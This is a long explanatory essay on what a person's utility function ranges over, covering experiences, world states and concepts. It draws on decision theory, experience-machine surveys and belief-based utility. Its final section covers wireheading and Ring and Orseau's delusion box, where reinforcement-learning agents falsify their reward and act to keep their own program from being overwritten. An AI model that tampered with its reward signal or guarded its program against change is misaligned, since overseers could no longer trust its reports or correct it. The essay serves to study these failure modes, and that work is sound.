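# Whether a person's utility ranges over experiences, world states or their own concepts

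## What can a utility function range over?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, philosophers use them to say which choices are rational, and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) use them to state goals precisely enough for a machine to act on. Anyone who writes down a utility function has to specify its domain, which is the set of things it assigns numbers to. The three main candidates for the domain of a person's utility function are the person's experiences, states of the physical world, and the concepts in the person's own picture of the world. These candidates agree in most everyday cases but differ when someone believes a lie, never learns about an event, or is wrong about what exists.

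### Expected utility

Utility functions are most useful when a person is uncertain. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the case of someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat. The would-be sailor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the boat is seaworthy. A year afloat without storm damage has utility 200, a year afloat with storm damage has 20, and staying at home has 100 whatever the condition of the boat. To get the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each outcome it might lead to by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

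EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, and O₁ is the outcome of the action in state S₁. The expected utility of the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for home, so expected utility theory recommends the boat. Only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, and the theorist can put the zero point anywhere. If we doubled every utility and added seven, the boat would still have the higher expected utility.

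The phrase "storm damage" is ambiguous. A crack below the waterline that never leaks and that nobody ever finds is damage to the boat, but it makes no difference to anything the sailor experiences. Whether a year with that crack gets a utility of 20 or 200 depends on what the utility function ranges over.

### Mara and her brother

Mara's brother emigrated some years ago. She wants him to be well, and her only news of him is letters.

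The letters are observations, meaning what reaches a person or machine through its senses or input channels. The health of Mara's brother is part of the world state, which is how things are at a time, whether or not anyone observes them. Mara also has a world-model, the picture of the world she uses to predict and plan, and it includes the variable "my brother is well". She infers the value of that variable from the handwriting and tone of the letters and from whether he asks for money. Statisticians call a variable that is inferred from observations, rather than observed directly, a latent variable.

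The standard formal model of her position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has hidden states that change from one step to the next, partly in response to what the agent does. The agent never sees the state, only an observation whose probability depends on it, so she keeps a probability for each hidden state and revises these probabilities whenever an observation comes in. Say Mara starts out 80 per cent confident that her brother is well. If he is well, the chance of a cheerful letter is 0.9; if he is ill and would rather not worry her, it is 0.3. After one cheerful letter her confidence is

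(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92.

The reward in a POMDP usually depends on the hidden state and the action, so a modeller can use it to express a goal about the brother. The modeller could also make the reward depend only on the letters. In either case, the modeller chooses which hidden states to include.

Here are three ways to write down what Mara wants. They use only ones and zeros, which is crude because real wanting comes in degrees, but nothing below depends on that.

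- The experience function, U_exp(e), takes as its input everything Mara observes and feels. It equals 1 if her letters report that her brother is well and she feels reassured, and 0 otherwise.
- The world function, U_world(w), takes a physical state of the world. It equals 1 if a particular human body, picked out in physical terms, is alive and healthy, and 0 otherwise.
- The concept function, U_con(x), takes the value of the variable "my brother is well" in Mara's own world-model. It equals 1 if x is "yes" and 0 if x is "no".

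The concept function takes the variable itself as input, rather than Mara's estimate of it, because she wants him to be well and not merely to be 92 per cent confident that he is. Her estimate therefore has a separate column in the table.

| Case | Experience function | World function | Concept function | Mara's confidence that he is well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is well and she knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | High |
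| He is well and she never learns it | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls as the silence goes on |
| He is dead and the letters are forged | 1 | 0 | 0 | High |
| The man she takes for her brother is well, but is not her brother | 1 | 1 or 0, depending on which body the definition picks out | None, until someone settles what "my brother" refers to | High |

The example of the forged letters shows how a utility function over experiences differs from one over world states or Mara's own concepts. If the forger is skilled, Mara reads the same words and feels the same relief as she would if her brother were alive, so any function of her experiences must assign both situations the same utility.

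Only the case of mistaken identity distinguishes the world function from the concept function. Suppose a hospital swapped two infants, so that the boy Mara grew up with, who now writes to her from abroad, is not related to her, and her parents' biological son died young. A world function returns 0 if it identifies her brother by descent and 1 if it tracks the body of the boy she grew up with. Physics doesn't determine which to use. Mara's own concept doesn't obviously determine it either, because it combines two descriptions (her parents' son and the boy she grew up with) that she never had reason to distinguish.

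The three domains are more closely related than the table suggests. Experiences are events in the world, at least if they depend on what goes on in brains, so each world state w determines what Mara experiences in it, o(w). This makes U_exp(o(w)) a function of world states too, but one that ignores any difference between them that doesn't affect her experience. The world function can't be rewritten as a function of her experiences, because it assigns different utilities to the honest and the forged letters, which she experiences identically. Choosing between the two functions therefore means choosing which differences between world states should count. The concept function could also be written as a function of world states, U_con(φ(w)), if there were a map φ from world states to values of her variable. The difficulty of saying what φ is, or whether it exists, is called the pointers problem.

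*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, gives a reason not to take φ for granted. Traditional models of rational action put the agent outside the environment and allow her to represent it in every detail. A real agent is part of the world, so her model of the world has to fit inside it and must leave something out.

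A person can simplify her description of the world by merging states, which is harmless, or by dropping some outright, which is less so. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) drew this distinction in *Foundations of Statistics*, using the example of a dozen eggs. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can treat that egg as the whole "world". "The brown egg is rotten" is then a complete description of this small world, but it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 different states of the full dozen. The small world ignores the differences between those states, but every state of the larger world still has a place in it. A person may also drop states that she regards as virtually impossible, as Mara has done with the swapped infants. If a dropped state turns out to be the true one, a utility function defined on her small world is undefined for it.

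### What the representation theorems leave open

Representation theorems in decision theory derive a utility function from a person's preferences, but they don't determine what that function ranges over.

The best-known theorem comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. It starts from preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The history-of-economics site HET Website points out that this order is odd, since people eat apples, not probabilities, yet the theorem deduces how much the apples are worth from preferences among lotteries. For example, suppose Mara ranks three outcomes from best to worst: her brother is well and she knows it, he is well but she never hears, and he is dead and the letters are forged. If the best has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of the middle outcome is the probability p at which she is indifferent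 between getting it for certain and a lottery that yields the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, the middle outcome has utility 0.7. The theorem's axioms include completeness (she can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c) and independence (mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers). If her preferences satisfy the axioms, numbers found in this way reproduce all her preferences among lotteries.

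Someone had to list the three outcomes before Mara expressed any preferences. EconPort's teaching page *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* notes that the outcomes could be anything, including amounts of money, goods or events. The proof works for any of them.

Suppose an economist who believes only experiences matter rewrites the list in terms of what Mara reads. "Well and she knows" and "dead, with forged letters" become one outcome, "cheerful letters". Mara ranks the honest letters above silence from a healthy brother, and that silence above the forgeries. On the new list, she therefore prefers cheerful letters to silence and also silence to cheerful letters, and no utility function can represent both preferences. The axioms allow the economist to conclude either that Mara is irrational or that the new list merges two outcomes she distinguishes.

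Thoma explains that if outcomes can always be split more finely, the axioms rule out nothing. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c has cyclic preferences, which transitivity forbids. But relabeling the two appearances of a as "a when compared with b" and "a when compared with c" removes the cycle. Philosophers have therefore proposed rules for when two outcomes count as different. James Dreier counts them as different if there are circumstances in which the person actually has a strict preference between them. Philip Pettit does so if they differ in some quality the person cares about, where "caring" has to mean something other than preferring. John Broome does so only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other.

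Dreier's rule sensibly treats honest and forged letters as different outcomes for Mara if she prefers one to the other. But it derives the domain from her preferences, and the theorem needs a domain before it can be applied to preferences. Broome's rule makes the domain depend on what it is rational to mind. Theorists who follow it will distinguish the honest letters from the forged ones if they think it rational to mind something one will never find out, and merge them otherwise. They must therefore settle that question before they can use the theorem.

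Savage's theorem derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities, but it doesn't settle the domain either. He treats an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl has the consequence "six-egg omelet" if the egg is good, and "no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed" if it is rotten. Savage defines a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person", and he suggests calling consequences states of the person, as opposed to states of the world. This sounds like the experience function, but his list of possible consequences includes the well-being of others and the will of God. Suppose Mara's brother recovers from an illness abroad and she never hears of it. Savage's label suggests that nothing has happened to Mara, while his list suggests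 that something has, and his proof works on either reading.

One of Savage's assumptions seems to favor the experience function. He assumes that for every consequence there is an act that brings it about in every state of the world. Thoma calls this his most controversial assumption, because it requires an act that would make her very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow. For the experience function, the requirement is strange but conceivable: hiring a forger could put a cheerful letter in Mara's hands whatever has become of her brother. But the world function requires an act that makes her brother well even in a state in which he died last spring, and no act can do that. Taken literally, then, the theory fits experiences better than it fits facts about other people, whatever Savage lists as consequences. This is a weak argument for the experience function, because other decision theories,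 including Richard Jeffrey's, do without the assumption.

Even with the domain fixed, a derived utility function may not show what a person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record the objection that someone's preferences over acts could satisfy Savage's axioms and still have little to do with her actual beliefs and desires. As long as the letters Mara receives are honest, much of what she does (writing back, sending money, waiting for the post) fits a function of letters about as well as a function of her brother's health. Only unusual choices distinguish the two. Savage wanted decisions, not introspection, to settle preferences, at least in principle. For example, friends abroad might offer to go on writing cheerful letters if her brother dies. If Mara declines, that is some evidence that she wants more than letters, but she might also decline because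 the arrangement would spoil every later letter for her.

Theorists also disagree about what utility measures. Thoma contrasts Bentham and Mill, who took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain, with modern writers who take it to be strength of desire, and with others who regard it as only a convenient way to represent preferences. This dispute is separate from the one about utility's domain, because someone who takes utility to be strength of desire still has to say what the desire is for.

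### Why the question arises in AI alignment

An economist forecasting sales need not worry much about the domain, because the outcomes are shopping baskets and everyone can see what is in them. The domain matters more when a machine will act on the function. A capable system that maximises the experience function on Mara's behalf could score well by forging letters, and a designer would want to catch that beforehand. The obvious test is to apply the proposed definition to cases where the right answer is already known, but the designer can't do this without a domain that specifies what counts as a case.

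Vanessa Kosoy remarked that searching for a utility function first requires understanding what type of object it is, including its domain and the properties it must have. She was discussing online with Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, how an artificial general intelligence might acquire human values. Christiano had proposed defining the machine's goal through a simulated human who deliberates for a very long time in a virtual environment and then outputs a utility function. Kosoy wanted to infer the function directly from a description of a human, by searching for the one that makes it most reasonable to call that human an intelligent agent pursuing it. She thought the question of domain was hard mainly for "physicalist" agents, whose goals concern the physical universe.

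Christiano did not accept that anyone has to settle in advance what a utility function ranges over. He pictured the deliberating human assigning a number between 0 and 1 to each action the machine might take, and he was not yet convinced that this raised any problem. This is a real alternative, because Mara can rate the action "hire a forger" zero without having a view on whether her utility function ranges over letters or bodies. But the proposal leaves the question to her. She still has to decide during the long deliberation what is wrong with the forged letters, and the designers have to trust that she decides well.

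Kosoy objected mainly that the simulation would take too much computation. She expected that no feasible machine could optimise a goal defined through it, and that feasible utility functions would need more structure. She granted that preferences over actions might be enough to build a safe system without a theory of physicalist agents, but withdrew the concession in an edit to the same comment.

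More fundamentally, Christiano doubted that any map from states of affairs to how much he likes them represents his own behaviour well, since people's preferences may change over time, conflict with one another, or depend on the options available. Kosoy answered that the real test of a utility function is whether it is a good guide to what a person should do. Christiano's doubt is reasonable, but the question of what a utility function ranges over remains, because even a partial or inconsistent ranking has to rank items of some kind.

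Kosoy suggested testing a candidate utility function by comparing the values it gives to formally specified scenarios, and conceded that this would work only for fairly simple ones. Even the case of the forged letters, which is very simple, can't be specified formally without first deciding whether the scenario contains a brother or only his letters.

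## Do people want anything besides their own experiences?

The experience function gives honest letters and skilful forgeries the same utility, so it misrepresents Mara if she prefers the honest ones. But Mara is fictional, and whether real people have such preferences is partly a question of fact. Philosophers have studied it for fifty years mainly through one thought experiment, which some have recently put to students and paid volunteers in surveys. Economists have studied it by asking people whether they would choose what they expect to make them happiest.

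### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact she floated in a tank. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and while she is inside she takes everything for real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out. In a second version, from 1989, she plugs in for the rest of her life. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. One can set out the argument in five steps:

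1. If people wanted only experiences, anyone who understood the offer and trusted it would want to plug in, because the machine gives better experiences than ordinary life does.
2. Many people who understand the offer and trust it don't want to plug in.
3. So many people want something besides experiences.
4. The best explanation for this is that contact with reality is good for the person who has it.
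5. So experiences are not the only thing that is good for a person.

Only step 3, the conclusion about what people want, bears directly on the domain of a utility function, because the utility functions discussed here represent preferences. Philosophers have mostly sought to establish step 5, the conclusion about what is good for people. That conclusion would refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go well or badly for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains why the argument needs step 4. The fact that most people prefer reality doesn't by itself show anything about what is good, just as the fact that most people value wealth doesn't show that someone who doesn't value it is mistaken. The argument therefore has to be an inference to the best explanation, and any good rival explanation of why people refuse the machine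 weakens it.

Nozick suggested that people also want to do things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made world. David Chalmers has since argued that virtual things are real, which would change what a person gives up by plugging in. Nozick also imagined further machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn its user into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that she would have produced herself. The result machine ought to satisfy Mara if all she wants is a healthy brother, since it could cure him. Nozick still found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. If people share that reaction, a world function has to include who did what as well as how things turned out.

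In the 1989 text he also asked what we would wish for our children. Few parents would want a child to have a very satisfying life in which the critics only pretend to admire her work and her husband has affairs that she never discovers. This example is like the forged letters, but without the machine. Another of his arguments is weaker evidence that people want anything besides their own experiences. Most people would prefer a life in which happiness rises to one in which it falls, even if the total is the same. This preference is a reason not to simply add up happiness, but the experience function can accommodate it, because a person's whole sequence of experiences determines whether her happiness rises or falls.

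### The stranger on the train

A person can get what she wants without her life going any better. Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. His desire has been fulfilled, but he thought it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go any better.

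If Parfit is right about this, his utility is higher in the world where the stranger recovers, but his welfare is the same in both. A hedonist about welfare can therefore still need a utility function over world states, because she can accept that people want things other than experiences while denying that getting those things does them any good. The opposite combination is also possible. Nozick held in 1989 that a connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. On that view, someone who wants only pleasant experiences has a utility function over experiences and will harm herself by acting on it.

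Some people want to plug into the experience machine, and theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants imply that the machine gives them the better life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out this implication, which most of us find hard to accept. People usually think these theories avoid the problem because most of us want to live in reality, which the machine would not give us. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) also questions whether desire-based theories avoid it. This dispute about welfare doesn't change what a person's utility ranges over, since her wanting or refusing to plug in shows something about her own preferences whichever side is right.

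### Why people might refuse the machine

Refusing the experience machine is evidence that someone wants more than experience only if she isn't refusing for some other reason. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein proposed in 2000 that the wish for reality comes from the pursuit of happiness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the desire for pleasure governs how all our other desires form, so even a choice that seems contrary to pleasure comes from that desire. The encyclopedia objects that this assumes psychological hedonism, the theory that people are motivated only by pleasure, which the refusals seem to contradict. To defend the theory, Silverstein would have to assume unconscious desires for which there is no independent evidence.

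Someone who still refuses the machine after hearing the terms a second time accepts that it would make her happy, so she isn't treating reality as a mere means to happiness. Her wish for reality may well have grown out of the pursuit of pleasure, as a miser's love of money may have grown out of what money buys. But a utility function represents what people want now, however they came to want it. So even if Silverstein's reply is true, it weakens the inference from people wanting reality to reality being good more than it weakens the claim that people want it.

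Distrust and failures of imagination are more ordinary explanations for refusing the machine. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original story to 79 first-year students and asked them to explain their choices. Sixty-six of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Those students were answering a different question, but even without them about 44 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so more than three quarters of the remaining students still chose reality.

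Others refused for the sake of people they would leave behind. One of Weijers's students mentioned responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in a later study by Guido Löhr wrote that he or she could not ignore a husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as possible distortions, because nobody in the story needs looking after and the question concerns only what is good for the person plugging in. The answers may be useless as evidence about welfare, but they are hard to dismiss as evidence about what people want, since a utility function over experiences alone leaves out the wish that one's husband and son be all right.

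The most researched explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. Readers of the original story believe they live in reality, so plugging in would mean giving up everything familiar.

### What the surveys measure

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine story. A man comes to your door, explains that your brain has been in an experience machine all along by mistake, and asks whether you want to unplug. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, De Brigard put the question to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. Some were told nothing about their real lives, some were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

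Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and has enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made both lives equally happy. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of workshop slides, reports results from larger groups of American adults recruited online.

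| Survey | Respondents | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 students | The original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already inside, life outside unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already inside, in prison outside | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Already inside, rich in Monaco outside | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 77 students | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
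| Rowland, 2017 | 81 online volunteers | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 online volunteers | One's own choice, happier in the machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 online volunteers | The same, but family and friends have entered machines of their own | 68% |

A little algebra helps in reading these numbers. Let Δh be how much better a person expects her experiences to be inside the machine than outside, b the value she puts on reality in the same units, and s the strength of her attachment to whatever life she has now. She accepts the original offer if

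Δh > b + s,

and when De Brigard tells her that she is already inside, she stays if

Δh > b − s.

A refusal of the original offer doesn't show whether people want something besides their own experiences or just prefer the status quo. De Brigard's version reverses the story, so status quo bias favors the machine, as Rowland notes, following Weijers. The share choosing the machine rises from 16 to 46 per cent, which suggests that the bias is substantial, but not that people want only experiences. If the two offers were otherwise alike, the share choosing the machine without status quo bias would lie between those figures, so a majority would still choose reality.

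The offers were not quite alike, and De Brigard's groups were small. In a group of 24, a result of 46 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 28 to 65 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that 13 per cent chose reality when the story was reversed, but that figure comes only from the prison version, where reality is unappealing. Comparing the prison and Monaco versions shows that the quality of life outside the machine matters to people. The machine is the familiar life in both, so status quo bias can't explain why 87 per cent stay in the prison version and 50 per cent in the Monaco version.

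Attachment to the present life need not be a bias, either. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she knows. Weijers later suspected that this might explain most or all of the apparent status quo bias, and his own later survey supports this. Once respondents read that their family and friends had all entered separate machines, the share choosing the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Much of what people want from reality seems to be other people. If they place little value on a reality without those people, that is therefore poor evidence for the experience function. Someone who stays out only while her family is there wants her real family, because the machine offers enhanced imitations of them whether or not they are outside.

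Weijers's 2014 study also separates several influences by changing the story one step at a time. Removing distractions from the original story, with respondents still choosing for themselves, raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Having them choose for a stranger, Boris, added 12 points, and saying that he had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12. Only the last change isolates status quo bias. Choosing for a stranger also removes the respondent's own attachments and changes the question from what she wants to what is good for somebody else. Weijers asked what would be the best thing for Boris to do "for himself", ignoring his family and friends.

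That wording suits a study of hedonism, but it measures judgments about welfare rather than what people want. A person might think Boris better off in the machine and still not want to enter it, just as Parfit could want the stranger cured without expecting to benefit. Löhr (2018) mentions in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. Researchers have read this as a sign of irrational bias. It may be one, but we would also expect it from people who want things besides their own welfare.

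Rowland's version comes closest to the choice between honest and forged letters. Both of Boris's possible lives are equally happy, so Δh is zero, and 73 of 81 people said that he should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer "it makes no difference", and that even a person who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters has some reason to choose reality when both lives are equally happy. Rowland answers the first objection by citing the participants' written explanations. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself. The second objection is harder to answer, so the result is good evidence that b is above zero for most people, but no evidence of how large it is.

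Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent chose pleasure when it came from the machine and 53 per cent when it came from the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The pill also leaves the user in touch with the world. She still sees her real friends and does her real job, but her feelings no longer fit the circumstances. So we can't tell from the 24-point gap how much of the resistance to the machine is fear of strange technology and how much is a wish to stay in touch with the world. If Mara took such a pill, she would feel cheerful about her brother's letters whatever was in them, but she could still read them.

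Professional philosophers are less willing to enter the machine than most of these groups. Of the 1,642 who answered the question in 2020, 77 per cent said they would not enter and 13 per cent said they would, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Training may not make their answers more reliable. Löhr found that philosophers answered different versions of the story only slightly more consistently than laypeople, and were about as likely to resist its assumptions.

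### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people about more familiar choices than the tank, such as those between jobs or places to live. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a representative telephone survey of Americans, and 633 students at Cornell. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows six. Respondents said which job they thought would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose. Some answered only one of the two questions, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second.

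In 83 per cent of cases, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. Agreement ranged from well below 50 per cent to above 95 per cent, depending on the scenario, the group and the question. It was lowest in scenarios modeled on what students considered the important decisions in their lives. Where one option paid more, people were more likely to choose it than to predict that it would make them happier. Benjamin and colleagues also asked about other consequences of each option. Of these, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status best explained people's choices when expected happiness was held constant. None of them predicted choice nearly as well as people's own expected happiness did.

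People's choices can match their predictions of their own happiness even when they want something else. Suppose Mara cares only about her brother's health and is happy when she believes he is well. She will expect to be happier with whatever option is better for him, so her choices will match her predictions every time, though her happiness is only a by-product. An experience function and a world function favour the same option in most everyday choices. We should therefore expect a high rate of agreement with either, and the 83 per cent does not measure the share of utility that consists of experience.

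The exceptions are more informative, but some of them may still be choices between experiences. A sense of purpose and a feeling of control are both experiences, so someone who gives up some happiness for either may only be trading one experience for another that questions about happiness don't measure. Someone who accepts less happiness so that her family will have more is much harder to describe with a utility function over experiences. She might still be after the satisfaction of knowing that they are happy, but her prediction of her own happiness should already include that satisfaction.

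All these choices were hypothetical, as the researchers acknowledge. They later questioned 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital residencies to the national matching program. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues report that the trade-offs implied by these rankings differed substantially from those implied by the well-being the students expected. Ratings of life satisfaction came closer to the real choices than ratings of happy feelings did. When students rate their lives as a whole, they can consider things other than feelings, such as whether they are becoming the doctors they hoped to be.

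### Paying to keep a belief

Other behavior suggests that people do want some states of mind for their own sake. People sometimes avoid free information, even though on the standard theory it can't make them worse off, because they can always ignore it. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi (2009) found that investors look at their portfolios less often when markets are falling. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness that a genetic test can predict. Few took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were too optimistic about their chances and made decisions about saving, work and children as if they did not carry the disease.

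Economists explain such behavior with belief-based utility, in which a person's utility depends on what she believes as well as on what happens. For example, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) extended expected utility theory to include feelings people have before they learn an outcome, such as anxiety and suspense.

Mara can show how this works. A letter from her brother has arrived and lies unopened, and nothing in it could help her to help him. She is 80 per cent confident that he is well. On the probabilities given earlier, there is a 78 per cent chance that the letter is cheerful, which would raise her confidence to about 92 per cent, and a 22 per cent chance that it isn't, which would lower it to about 36 per cent. On average her confidence stays at 80 per cent, as it must if she reasons correctly. Now let v(p) be the utility of being confident to degree p. If v(p) = p, opening the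 letter makes no difference to her expected utility. But if bad news hurts more than good news comforts, v is concave, meaning that it flattens out as confidence rises. Take v(p) = √p:

- Leaving the letter sealed: √0.80 ≈ 0.894
- Opening it: 0.78 × √0.92 + 0.22 × √0.36 ≈ 0.88

So she leaves it unopened. If she hated suspense more than bad news, v would curve the other way and she would open it.

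The function v takes Mara's estimate as its input, so it is neither the world function nor the concept function. Since beliefs and the feelings that go with them are in her mind, belief-based utility supports the experience side. But it can't account for everything she wants. A bad letter frightens her because she wants her brother to be well. Nozick made the same point about pleasure. A person enjoys his success because he thinks it is real, and he wants the success itself. Avoiding a letter is also much milder than hiring a forger. Someone who wanted only high confidence would gladly take the forged letters, provided she could forget ordering them.

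People may also avoid medical tests because of consequences in the world, such as the effect of a bad result on their insurance or their relatives. The optimism that Oster and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that at least some people give up accuracy for comfort even when a lot depends on being accurate.

### How much experience counts

Almost everyone wants good experiences. In the surveys used in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, 97 per cent of people preferred the idea of being happy to that of being unhappy, and more than 70 per cent wanted to be happier than they were. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) How much happiness people consider ideal differs between cultures, which counts against the view that everybody is trying to get as much of it as possible. It counts less against the experience function,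 which can also give high numbers to calm or solemn experiences.

The evidence from choices makes a person's own expected happiness the most important single influence that researchers have measured, and many people would give up reality for enough of it. In the clearest recent version of the machine, about two in five said that they should. But when happiness is equal on both sides, most people side with reality, and many of those who refuse the machine do so for the sake of other people. A function of experiences alone can't represent either attitude. A function of world states can represent both and still give experience most of the weight:

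U(w) = a · h(o(w)) + b · r(w).

Here h measures how good a person's experiences o(w) are for her, and r(w) covers everything else she wants, such as a brother's health. The experience function is the special case in which b is zero. It is a good approximation for people with a small b as long as their letters are accurate. It goes wrong whenever somebody finds a way to produce the experience that is easier than producing the thing itself.

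## What goes wrong when utility is defined on rewards or sensory signals?

Suppose Mara's brother falls ill and has a 0.5 chance of being well by spring. Mara can send help, which raises the chance to 0.8, or spend the same money on a forger. For simplicity, assume that honest letters bring good news exactly when he is well.

| Plan | Chance of good news | Chance that her brother is well |
|---|---|---|
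| Send help | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hire the forger | 1 | 0.5 |

With utilities of one and zero, each chance is also an expected utility. Someone who maximises a function of the letters hires the forger (1 against 0.8), while someone who maximises a function of the brother's condition sends help (0.8 against 0.5). The first person would hire the forger even if help cured the brother 99 times out of 100, because the forger never fails.

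Mara would probably refuse the forger, as most people refuse the experience machine. But engineers often build machines whose goal is a signal. In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to make the total as large as it can. Wireheading means getting a high reward by changing the signal directly instead of changing what it was meant to measure. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) traces the word to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

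### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they could. The paper bases its agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but it is useful for questions like this one because its failures can't be due to a lack of intelligence.

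Ring and Orseau put a box between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program, d, for the box to run. The environment responds with an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. They compare four agents, which differ mainly in what their utility depends on.

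| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
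| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out hypotheses about the environment | Avoids constant use of it |

For the reinforcement-learning agent the argument takes a few lines. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

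P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.8, the same as Mara's chance of good news after sending help, the agent turns to the box once it is about 83 per cent sure that the box is real. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become that sure.

The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it can learn little from a program it wrote itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the argument, adds that this depends on the box being unable to generate random observations. But the agent is not much use to Mara, because it would be as interested in her brother's decline as in his recovery if both were equally hard to predict.

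Ring and Orseau's next result gives a reason to doubt that an agent with permanent maximum reward would be harmless. They let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program, and considered a simple case in which the only alternative program would set the box to output zeros. The reinforcement-learning agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its own program intact. The reinforcement-learning agent falsifies only its reward, so it still receives accurate information about everything else and can use that information to protect its program.

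Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because the arguments are not full proofs. The results also concern agents that are built to plan how to maximise a signal. Alex Turner's objection, discussed below, is about the separate question of whether training a machine with rewards turns it into such an agent.

### Learning from corrupted rewards

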